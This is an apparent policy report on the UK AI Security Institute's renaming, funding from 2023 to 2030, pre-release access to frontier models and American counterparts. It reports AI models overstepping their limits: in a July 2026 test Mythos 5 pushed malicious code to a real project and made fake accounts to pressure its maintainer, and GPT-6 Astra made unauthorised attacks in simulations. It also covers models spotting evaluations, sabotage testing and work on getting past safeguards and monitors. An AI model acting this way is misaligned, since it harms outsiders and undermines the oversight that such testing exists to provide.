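The October announcement is better evidence that the framing had been accepted than anything Kyle said in 2025, because it came from the Treasury, which controls the money, and from a different government. It also meets Floyd's condition for securitisation, since officials justified the spending by citing the threats. It does not show that the renaming led to the award. Frontier models had become much better at cyberattacks by then, so the Treasury might have given the same reason without the renaming.

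### What ministers intended

Kyle explained the renaming at the time in an interview that Brooksl reported for ITN, saying he wanted "to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". He said that since taking office he had seen the institute's staff examine new models for chemical, biological and radiological dangers, and he wanted to reassure people that somebody was doing this. His account fits Hogarth's claim about continuity and does not imply that the institute needed rescuing. But Kyle was defending his own decision on camera, and if he had chosen the name to please Washington or impress the Treasury, he would probably not have said so.

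Journalists were blunter. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, described the renaming as mainly an attempt to win Trump's favour, and called it sensible. It argued that campaigners had made safety harder to defend by linking it to bias and ethics, which Republicans disliked, and that calling the work "security" might make it less partisan. Meyer also thought Britain was aligning itself with the United States. If Transformer was right, ministers gave up work on bias partly to protect work on catastrophic risks, which is the trade-off this report assesses. However, Transformer and Meyer were interpreting events from outside, and their evidence is mostly that the renaming came close to the Paris summit.

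Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, gave The Cognitive Revolution a long interview in March 2026, *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* (2026). Its published summary covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and loss of control, but not the change of name. No known interview or memoir settles whether ministers or officials feared for the institute and chose the new words to protect it. To settle that, someone who saw the advice Kyle received before Munich would have to say what officials expected to happen to the institute if it kept its old name.

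## The budget from 2023 to 2030

Nearly all the public figures for the institute's funding are plans, not records of spending. Ministers announced sums in 2023, 2025 and 2026, but each time they left out information needed to compare them, usually the years the money covered. Even so, the figures show that the institute's budget was secure within months of its renaming but grew only much later.

### What ministers promised in 2023

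The £100 million that launched the taskforce in April 2023 was an initial sum, not an annual budget. It came on top of £900 million that the UK government had just committed to computing power, and it also had to fund the taskforce's duties outside safety. By October, Rishi Sunak was describing the same £100 million as "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world" (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). The institute began without those other duties, and it is unclear how much of the money stayed with them. Counting the whole £100 million therefore probably overstates the institute's first safety budget.

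In November 2023, the UK government promised to keep funding the institute each year until 2030 at the 2024/25 level. The launch paper gave no figure for 2024/25, so readers cannot use it to check whether Labour kept the promise. If the £100 million was split equally over two years, the promise was worth £50 million a year and Labour later exceeded it, but if most of the money was for 2024/25, Labour fell short.

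The paper also placed the institute within the government's research and development (R&D) budget and gave it priority use of the AI Research Resource, a publicly funded computing service for researchers. This computing time need not appear in the institute's own budget, so that budget may understate the institute's resources.

### Four years at £60 million

In June 2025, four months after the renaming, the chancellor Rachel Reeves pledged £240 million for the institute in a Spending Review, which set departmental budgets. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported this as part of £2 billion for carrying out the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The pledge looked like a large new award because it was given as a single total.

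The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the yearly figures in its R&D plans in October. It allocated the institute £66 million for 2025/26, the year already under way, and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). Reeves's £240 million was therefore £24 million less than four more years at £66 million would have provided.

The table converts these sums into 2025/26 prices, assuming for illustration that prices rise by 2 per cent a year. The last column adds the £120 million that the Treasury announced in October 2026, assuming it is spread evenly over the same four years.

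| Financial year | Announced budget | Value in 2025/26 prices | With the £120 million spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April 2023 | £100 million initially, for the taskforce | – | – |
| 2024/25 | No figure in the launch paper, which promised to repeat this year's amount until 2030 | – | – |
| 2025/26 | £66 million | £66 million | – |
| 2026/27 | £60 million | £59 million | £90 million |
| 2027/28 | £60 million | £58 million | £90 million |
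| 2028/29 | £60 million | £57 million | £90 million |
| 2029/30 | £60 million | £55 million | £90 million |

Going from £66 million to £60 million is a cash cut of 9 per cent. If inflation is 2 per cent a year, prices will be about 8 per cent higher after four years, so £60 million in 2029/30 will buy roughly what £55 million bought in 2025/26. That is a real cut of about 16 per cent, or 19 per cent if inflation is 3 per cent. To keep its buying power at 2 per cent inflation, the institute would have needed about £277 million over the four years, £37 million more than Reeves gave it.

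General inflation is a rough guide to the institute's costs, because the institute competes with AI companies for researchers, whose pay may rise faster than other prices. However, the Spending Review also funded a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource. If the institute still has priority access to that resource, it may have gained computing power that does not appear in its own budget line.

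DSIT said in a footnote to that line that the money reflected "planned activity to maintain current operations", which is odd given the cash cut. Perhaps 2025/26 included one-off costs, so that £60 million would pay for the same work, or perhaps officials expected the institute to find savings. Of the nine bodies and programmes in DSIT's table, only the institute and Britain's contributions to European Union programmes get less money at the end of the period than at the start. DSIT explained the European fall in some detail but did not explain the institute's.

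Meanwhile DSIT's R&D budget was growing faster than inflation, so the institute's share of it was shrinking. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that its new name had given it a special claim on public money. In January the government had agreed to "support and grow" the institute, but the June settlement continued its funding without increasing it.

### How secure the money was

The institute did gain the ability to plan ahead. The Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), which lobbies for research funding, noted in its *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) that this was the first multi-year budget since 2022 and welcomed the security it gave. An institute that recruits scarce specialists benefits from this security more than most, because few people will leave a well-paid job for a team whose money might run out in a year.

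The institute's funding was this secure partly because it was a research body. The government counts R&D as capital spending, along with buildings and equipment. DSIT (2026) told Parliament in a memorandum that the Spending Review had set its capital budgets for 2029/30 but not its day-to-day budgets. The institute could therefore plan a year further ahead than if the department had funded it from its day-to-day budget. Ministers had put it in the R&D budget in 2023, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, so the extra year was not a result of the security framing.

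The plans are not binding. DSIT called its figures a guide and said that it might move money between years, reallocate unspent money and give less to work that was not delivering results. During 2025/26 it moved £180 million of its funding for European programmes into later years. A minister could reduce the institute's £60 million in the same way without a change in the law.

Parliament would also find it hard to notice if the institute spent more or less than its budget. In the memorandum, DSIT put AI under a single budget heading with broadband, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, and its summary of the main areas of spending has no line for the institute. The £66 million is therefore best read as the amount the institute had permission to spend in 2025/26, and its actual spending may be higher or lower.

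### The institute among other AI projects

According to Highways Magazine, the £2 billion for the Action Plan covers the same four years as the institute's £240 million, so the institute's share was 12 per cent. In 2025 the government was also prepared to spend up to £500 million, about twice what it gave the institute to test AI models, on a new Sovereign AI Unit that would help British companies become "national AI champions". Civil Service World listed that sum along with £48 million for PhD students in technology, and the law firm Pinsent Masons noted up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh.

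Other announcements of that period followed the same pattern. In the Spring Statement of March 2025, six weeks after the renaming, DSIT received £42 million for one year to try out AI in public services, equal to nearly two thirds of the institute's budget for that year. In the Budget of November 2025, ministers announced money for AI skills, computing capacity and "growth zones". DSIT did not mention the institute in its account of what it gained from the two events.

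This is a problem for the growth framing in particular. In June 2025 the institute got its money from a programme meant to produce growth, but it had to compete there with projects that could lead to companies, jobs and data centres. Testing contributes to growth indirectly, and a chancellor cannot easily point to that contribution in a speech.

The institute's £240 million was also the smallest line in DSIT's table, about 0.4 per cent of the department's £58.5 billion R&D budget over four years. Closing it would have saved very little and caused some embarrassment abroad, where the government was proud of it. A sceptic can reasonably argue that a body this cheap and well known would have survived without being presented as serving national security and growth.

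The June settlement cannot resolve that argument, because a budget records what officials agreed but not why. The Treasury could have reached £60 million by planning to halve the institute's money and then giving way when colleagues described it as a defence against cyberattacks, or by carrying forward roughly what the institute was already getting. The second explanation fits the public record more easily, since the money runs to the end of the decade, as ministers had promised in 2023, and its stated purpose was to maintain existing work. The 2025/26 figure also supports it. The Treasury had confirmed DSIT's overall settlement for that year in October 2024, before the renaming, and the institute's £66 million for that year is more than the June settlement gave it for any later year. But DSIT may have divided up its 2025/26 settlement after the renaming in February 2025, so the first explanation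 remains possible.

### Staff

The institute's staff grew during these years even though its budget did not. In a speech on 12 October 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said the institute brought together "over a hundred" technical experts. If ministers were counting the same kinds of job each time, its technical staff had roughly tripled since November 2024. The extra £120 million did not contribute to this growth, because the Treasury announced it twelve days after the speech.

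A team can grow on a flat budget if it starts with more money than its first staff cost, as the institute probably did. The taskforce had its £100 million before it had a research team, and hiring specialists takes time.

If a hundred technical experts earned £150,000 each, a deliberately generous assumption for public employees, their salaries would come to £15 million a year. That is a quarter of £60 million, and it would leave £45 million for pensions, other staff, computing and grants to outside researchers. At the same salary, the £6 million cut would have funded 40 posts. Although the cut was small relative to the budget, it could have removed a large share of the technical team if managers had taken it from salaries rather than other spending.

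Narayan's own comparison in that speech was with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little because the state lacked the means to enforce them. He argued that laws need expert institutions behind them. By that standard, a hundred experts are a better start than four inspectors, although the inspectors, unlike the institute, had a law to enforce.

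### The increase of October 2026

The institute's first clear budget increase came on 24 October 2026, when HM Treasury announced "an additional £120 million" for it. This was twenty months after Kyle's speech in Munich, and under a different government. Koopman (2026) confirmed the sum in City AM four days later, on Budget day, as part of a package of more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms.

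The size of this increase depends on how many years the £120 million covers. The Treasury did not specify, though in the same announcement it gave the cost of its research on AI and jobs as £10 million "per year". If the £120 million covers the four years of the existing settlement, the total rises by half, from £240 million to £360 million, an average of £90 million a year. Even after inflation, the institute's budget would then be about a quarter larger in 2029/30 than it was in 2025/26.

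But the first of those years was already more than half over when the chancellor, John Healey, presented the Budget. If the money starts in April 2027 and runs for three years, the institute's annual budget would rise to £100 million. If it runs for only two, the budget would be £120 million a year until March 2029 and then fall back to £60 million, which would make it hard to offer permanent jobs. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) also refers to a future spending review, in which ministers could change the funding for the later years again.

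Under any of the first three timetables, the award more than reverses the 2025 cut, since the institute would have needed only about £37 million to keep pace with inflation. The Treasury also provided the money in a difficult year. Its Budget document cites a forecast that debt interest would cost an average of £14 billion a year more than expected in the spring. The increase is therefore stronger evidence of political support than it would have been in an easier year.

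Some of the money will pay for new duties. The Treasury said the institute would use it for testing, research and developing technical standards. Earlier that month, Narayan had said the institute would play a significant part in shaping international thinking about such standards. If the institute has to take on more work, increasing its budget by half will not increase its testing of models by half.

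*Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Healey also gave another £60 million to the Sovereign AI Fund, the government's investor in British AI companies, and £60 million to a related scheme for buying research from those companies. Together these equal the institute's £120 million. In the 2025 Spending Review, the government had promised the Sovereign AI Unit up to twice as much as the institute, so the institute did much better against its main rival for AI money in this package.

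The security framing may have helped secure this increase, given the Treasury's stated reasons for the award, but any effect was slow or came only after events had made the threats easier to believe. The institute had carried its new name through two Budgets' worth of AI announcements without an increase, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the money to recent security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

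The framing also brought money to other bodies. Healey gave £165 million to a biosecurity initiative, £70 million to a centre for finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure, £60 million to a "National Cyber Shield" and £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit. The total, £335 million, is nearly three times the institute's award. The biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in computing, model credits and technical support from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose models the institute tests.

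The agentic unit is the closest to the institute's work. Koopman reported that it would detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, a problem also known as loss of control. The institute studies whether models could behave this way, while the unit would deal with systems that already have. If ministers set it up as a separate body, it could make the institute's findings more useful, but it would also compete for the same scarce specialists. In a later spending review, the Treasury could ask why it needs to pay for both.

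## Access to models before release

The institute can do little with its money and staff if companies give it nothing to test. Access is voluntary, so each developer decides what to share and on what terms. Since late 2024 the leading American companies have mostly cooperated, and some have given the institute deeper access to their systems. In September 2026, however, Anthropic withheld a new model from the institute for the first time, and the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back others.

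### What access consists of

The earlier a model is tested, the more its developer can correct before launch. With a month's notice of a problem, the developer might retrain the model or strengthen its defences, but with three days it can do little except postpone the release. However, early testers usually receive a "snapshot", a saved copy of a model still in development, which may behave differently from the released version.

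The level of access testers get matters as much as when they get it. A tester with ordinary access types requests as a customer would, and the model refuses the dangerous ones because of its safeguards, the training and filters that block harmful answers. This shows whether the safeguards work, but not how much the model could help an intruder attacking a hospital who got around them. The developer has to switch safeguards off for testers to measure that. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute has tested models with some safety filters disabled and with access to the open internet. OpenAI has confirmed that outside evaluators used its models in "reduced-safeguard configurations" unlike those it offers the public.

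Testers can learn even more from information that customers never see, such as the full text of a model's reasoning as it works through a task. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) could read this text for Anthropic's models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5, so they had less evidence of why GPT-5 acted as it did. By July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's list of its publications, staff were also attacking the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own systems, work that exposes a company's defences as well as its product.

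If a company allows only a few days for testing, its model may look safer than it is. The institute found that its standard tests, which cap how much computing an AI agent can use, understate what the agent can do. It also found that raising the cap changes how fast the technology appears to be advancing. A rushed test is likely to understate a model's abilities in the same way.

Outsiders can judge only the tests that the institute is free to publish, and Kyle said in Munich that some results would stay private. The institute does not publish a list of the models it requested but did not get, so there may have been more refusals than are publicly known.

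### From promises to tests

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models. At Bletchley Park that November, a larger group of companies agreed to work with governments on testing models before and after release. Neither promise specified how early a company would hand over a model or which safeguards it would remove.

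The companies were slow to give the institute access. The institute said in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release, but in April Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet allowed this, and that only Google DeepMind had given some early access. In May the institute published its first technical results, which covered leading models that the institute did not name.

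The institute published its first pre-release test of a named model in November 2024, a year after the Bletchley summit. That test covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a second, published in December, covered OpenAI's o1. The institute ran both tests with its American counterpart, under an April 2024 agreement to test models jointly and share access to them.

Two of the three companies in Sunak's announcement had let the institute test a model before release, and disclose the testing, while it was still called the AI Safety Institute. This suggests that the security framing did not get the institute its access. At most, the framing helped it keep or improve that access.

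### The record since the renaming

In September 2025 the institute described "ongoing voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI to make their models more secure. In December it signed a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 it began working with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Such a memorandum records what both sides intend and normally creates no legal duty, and agreeing to do research together does not commit a company to hand over every new model. By late October 2026 the institute had devoted posts to named models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none to a named Google model, though this may only mean that Google prefers to keep results private.

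The table lists the main published tests of American models since the renaming.

| Results published | Model | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release snapshot | No confirmed sabotage of safety research |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | First model to complete a simulated attack on a company network |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Second model to do so, in 2 of 10 attempts |
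| May 2026 | Newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | First model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | More unauthorised attacks on software suppliers, in simulations, than earlier OpenAI models |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Broke into a better defended simulated network in every completed run |
| December 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release version | Considered that it might be under evaluation in 96 per cent of cases |

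Not every entry is evidence of early access, since the institute can also test a model after launch. The clearest cases involve Anthropic. Besides the Opus 4.5 and Mythos 5.2 tests, the institute examined pre-release snapshots of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in April 2026. It tested whether they would sabotage AI safety research, as an AI company's own models might if they worked against their developer.

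Most of the published cyber results come from "ranges", networks of simulated computers that a model must break into step by step without human help. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step intrusion into a company. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a "step up" in a field that was already advancing quickly. GPT-5.5 then passed 71.4 per cent of the institute's expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

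Within about two weeks, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The institute had already shortened its estimate of the doubling time of AI cyber capabilities from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

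The institute also tests "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, so it doesn't need companies' permission. By mid-2026 it had found that the best of these models matched, on cyber tasks, leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. This gap gives a rough measure of what the institute gains from companies' consent. If every American developer stopped cooperating, it could still study comparable hacking abilities with the safeguards removed, but around half a year late, when criminals could download the same models. The delay could be longer, because the institute warned that open models might not match the latest advances as quickly.

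### Two results from December 2026

The first of the December results concerns a range called Zero Energy. The institute had built its earlier company network with weak defences. It designed Zero Energy in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps organisations defend their computers, adding stronger security controls and leaving no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

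GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 also noted that the model's cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A customer using the public version against a company with an alert security team would find an attack much harder. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol still shows how much changed between one generation of models and the next.

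The result quickly reached the NCSC. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. The institute could not have warned the NCSC if OpenAI had not agreed to disable the safeguards.

The other result concerns alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as its developers and users intend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, so good behaviour in such a test is weak evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use.

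Anthropic's own figure for the same model was 43 per cent (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The two figures do not conflict, because Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and counted only the cases in which the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. As cheema complained, Anthropic did not say how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

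The institute therefore learns more from pre-release access about what a model can do than about how it will behave. A model that succeeds on Zero Energy has shown that it can break into a network, whether or not it detected that the network was simulated, but a model could show restraint in a test that it would not show after release. Because tests of hacking give clearer results, pre-release access may favour the institute's security work over its work on loss of control, whatever ministers choose to emphasise.

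### What can go wrong when a company lends a model

Companies and the public take a risk when the institute tests a model without its usual safeguards. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test. Some of the AI agents had gone beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) said that no real-world harm resulted, but called it a serious incident.

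The institute had run the test 122 times across several models and found irregularities in 10 runs, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*. Of the 19 unauthorised actions it identified, Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs had irregularities, and that the institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

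After the institute lost control of models it was testing, Anthropic investigated its model's behaviour and published the findings on the same day in October as the institute published its own. A developer might reasonably have stopped giving the institute models instead, but Anthropic had a reason to investigate and publish, since the incident reflected badly on its model as well as on the institute's security. By the time it published, however, Anthropic had also released a model that the institute had not been allowed to test.

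### The refusal of September 2026

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, for approved organisations only. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that only American bodies had received the model for vetting, and that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. The company said it was working with the American government to widen access in the United States and abroad as quickly as possible. When asked about the omission, the Cabinet Office said the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic and other companies, but did not explain why it had not received this model.

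In June, the United States had temporarily restricted exports of the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in effect barring foreign users from both (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The institute was testing Mythos 5 by late July, so the ban did not keep it out for long. Still, the restrictions had shown that the US government could decide which foreigners used an American model.

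The American government's role became public on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy in the White House, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. Donald Trump had met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations two days earlier. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, writes that a British official confirmed the report and that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model. An American official gave Politico two reasons for the request: the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and the developers were "American companies".

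The official also said that this had been American policy with every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with Jones's account that the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without such testing. Perhaps American agencies had already finished with OpenAI's model, or perhaps officials were more worried about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had designed for cybersecurity and the life sciences and released with looser safeguards. Or the White House may have settled on a general rule only later in the month and then described it as long-standing.

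It is unclear how many models the institute missed. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September, but neither company had confirmed this. If he was right, the institute could still use the public versions like any other customer, but it lost the chance to test the models early and without safeguards. It кept publishing on models it already had, and on 28 September, with the request still in force, it reported GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations.

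The July incident may have made American officials more willing to withhold new models from Britain, since the institute had let two American models act against outsiders only weeks before Mythos 5.1 appeared. However, neither the official's explanation nor Anthropic's announcement mentioned the incident, and the June restrictions came before it. A more general wish to control the most capable models explains both episodes.

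### What the government meant on 12 October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision. The Straits Times wrote in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) that American developers could again give the institute early access "without running afoul" of the Trump administration. Butcher (2026) called the reversal "a big win for the UK" in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*.

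The next day the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute's scientists were "now conducting" evaluations of the latest models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". Given the Telegraph's report, that "work" almost certainly refers to the talks that restored access. Ministers did not want to remind people that an ally had shut Britain out, so they presented the end of the dispute as cooperation.

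The announcement did not name the models or say that the institute would have them before release. Mythos 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and the models of 22 September had all launched by then, so tests beginning in October would have come too late to influence their launch. Washington had only withdrawn an objection, and the companies could still decide whether to share their models.

The December results for Mythos 5.2 are better evidence that early access had returned. Anthropic launched that model in November, so the institute must have received the pre-release version no later than about a month after the American reversal.

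Cavanaugh and Camilleri counted 17 days, but only from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. The gap for Mythos 5.1 was longer, because 40 days passed between its launch and the Telegraph's story, and a pre-release tester should have had access before the launch. In 2026, a model could complete a range in May that no model could complete in April, so a delay of six weeks or more is a serious loss.

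### Why companies kept cooperating

The simplest explanation for the institute's access is its technical skill. Companies get free work from specialists who are hard to hire, including former senior staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In February 2026 the institute published an automated way to break through the safeguards of the best-defended models, the kind of weakness a developer would want to know about before a criminal finds it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. Access also helps the institute maintain that skill, because it advertises "priority access to top models" to recruits, and the people it attracts give companies a reason to share their next model.

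Companies also have a political interest in a respected tester that cannot give them orders. A developer can let the institute test a model, learn from the results and still launch when it likes. The testing is still serious. The institute published the Zero Energy result although it was awkward for OpenAI, and it reported that GPT-6 Astra was worse than its predecessors at staying within bounds. But a developer risks less by giving the institute access to a model than by giving it to a regulator, which is one reason a law might change the relationship.

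Britain's links with Washington also matter, though they did not stop the White House from making its request. The two countries' institutes agreed to share access in 2024 and were still working together in July 2026, on a joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The NCSC belongs to an intelligence agency with close American partners. These ties may explain why the reversal came within weeks, but no American official has publicly said so.

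The September episode helps to separate these explanations. The institute was as skilled that month as in August and still had no legal powers, but the American government's attitude had changed, and Anthropic appears to have gone along with the change. Skill and the companies' own interest therefore explain why developers want to cooperate, but they can do so only if the American government allows it.

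The evidence that the security framing improved access is thin. Access did deepen after February 2025, and much of the published testing concerned the cyber threats that ministers had prioritised. A body still called the AI Safety Institute might also have met American hostility much earlier, given what JD Vance had said in Paris. But the companies had begun to cooperate under the old name, and they would have wanted more cyber testing anyway as models became better at hacking.

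The national security framing may even put the institute at a disadvantage with foreign governments. Allied scientists have a good argument for examining an advanced model early if it is mainly a scientific product with risks to users everywhere, but treating it as a matter of national security gives the country where it was built an obvious reason to examine it first and decide who comes next. The White House used that reasoning in September. It would probably have done so whatever Britain called its institute, but ministers who had justified the institute's work as national security were badly placed to object when the Americans applied the same principle to their own companies.

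## Comparable bodies in the United States and Britain

Nobody can observe how Britain's institute would have fared under its old name, but other public bodies did similar work in the same years and were described differently. The closest is the American institute that joined it in testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. The Trump administration also dropped "safety" from the American institute's name and tied its work to national security and economic growth more forcefully than British ministers did, but the American institute has still lost influence.

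### The American institute under its old name

The US AI Safety Institute began in November 2023, the same month as Britain's, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and measurement methods. Congress gave it $10 million in March 2024, far less than Britain had promised its own institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Like the British institute, it did security work while "safety" was still in its name. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a taskforce it formed with the defence and energy departments, the National Security Agency and others to test models for national security risks.

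Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety soon after returning to office in January 2025, but this did not abolish the institute. Kelly left early in February, and the White House left the institute's staff out of its delegation to the Paris summit. Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported on 19 February that NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs imminently, which would leave the institute "gutted". Fortune (2025) predicted that NIST would lose as many as 500 of its roughly 3,400 staff and described the institute as "effectively done for".

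The dismissals turned out to be much smaller. NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees in March, of whom 42 worked in the offices that handle semiconductor subsidies and none were technical staff, according to Axios (2025). By May, NIST said it had lost about 420 people, including voluntary departures, or about an eighth of its workforce. Some of them may have come from the institute. But the institute survived the worst of the cuts under the name AI Safety Institute, which suggests that even in Washington an institute could survive with "safety" in its name. Peter Kyle could not have known this when he announced the British institute's new name on 14 February, so the change may still have seemed prudent to him.

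### From safety to standards and innovation

US officials nearly kept the word "safety" in their institute's name. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft press release that gave the renamed body largely the same responsibilities. Five days later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

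Kyle had offered national security as the reason for the British institute's work, but Lutnick treated it as an excuse that earlier officials had used to hold companies back. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

Most of the duties in the same statement nonetheless concerned national security. CAISI was to test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", look for backdoors in the AI systems of America's adversaries, and work with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The list left out bias and loss of control, and an official could use the word "demonstrable" to exclude dangers that nobody has yet observed. Staff have not entirely abandoned the subject of loss of control,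 since CAISI's research blog has covered AI agents that cheat in tests.

An advocacy group's reaction, published in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the change as the institute's "core mission" continuing under a new name. That was a fair description of its testing work, but CAISI also acquired commercial duties. It was to be industry's main point of contact in government, resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries, and help secure American dominance of international standards. By March 2026, its list of focus areas began with spreading AI through the American economy and encouraging other countries to adopt American AI (NIST 2026).

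This growth framing is stronger than Britain's. British ministers argued that testing would lead to growth by making people trust AI, but they did not ask the testers to promote British products. The American government came close to asking its own testers to promote American ones. In May 2026 NIST also removed "safety" from the name of a consortium of outside organisations that advises on AI measurement, explaining that its goals now included innovation and adoption, according to The National (2026).

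### Money and access after the change

Renaming CAISI did not quickly bring it more money. Congress allocated it $10 million for 2026, the same as in 2024. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts its total for the year at about $15 million, because it could also draw on a $10 million loan, spread over two years, that a government technology fund made before the renaming. The think tank estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year to do a minimal version of the work the administration has assigned it, and $84 million to do all of it.

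In *NIST Budget Update*, Gates and Szakal (2026) set out the administration's later request to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027 and cut the budget for NIST's laboratories by 14 per cent. They justified the increase by American dominance of the AI market and the need to test for cyber, chemical and biological threats. This is the best American evidence that security and growth arguments can win money for a testing body. Officials prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, as the Institute for Progress points out, so the sudden jump in hacking ability in spring 2026 cannot explain it. That jump could plausibly explain the British increase of October 2026.

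Two things weaken this evidence. NIST planned to protect its work on quantum technology and biotechnology as well as AI, so CAISI may have benefited because AI was fashionable rather than because anyone feared it. And a budget request is only a proposal to Congress. In June, House members who wanted to authorise much more for CAISI in a separate bill faced a $20 million ceiling, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

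CAISI's access to models improved more clearly. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reported that in May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI plan. The national security taskforce from the Biden years was still expanding that month. Companies were willing to work with the renamed body, but they had also been willing to work with the AI Safety Institute, and any developer in the United States has reasons to stay on good terms with its government.

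### When security agencies take over

CAISI's standing in government fell as its access grew. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, attributes this to the discovery that Burns had worked for Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Axios, *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026), and the director of NIST took over temporarily.

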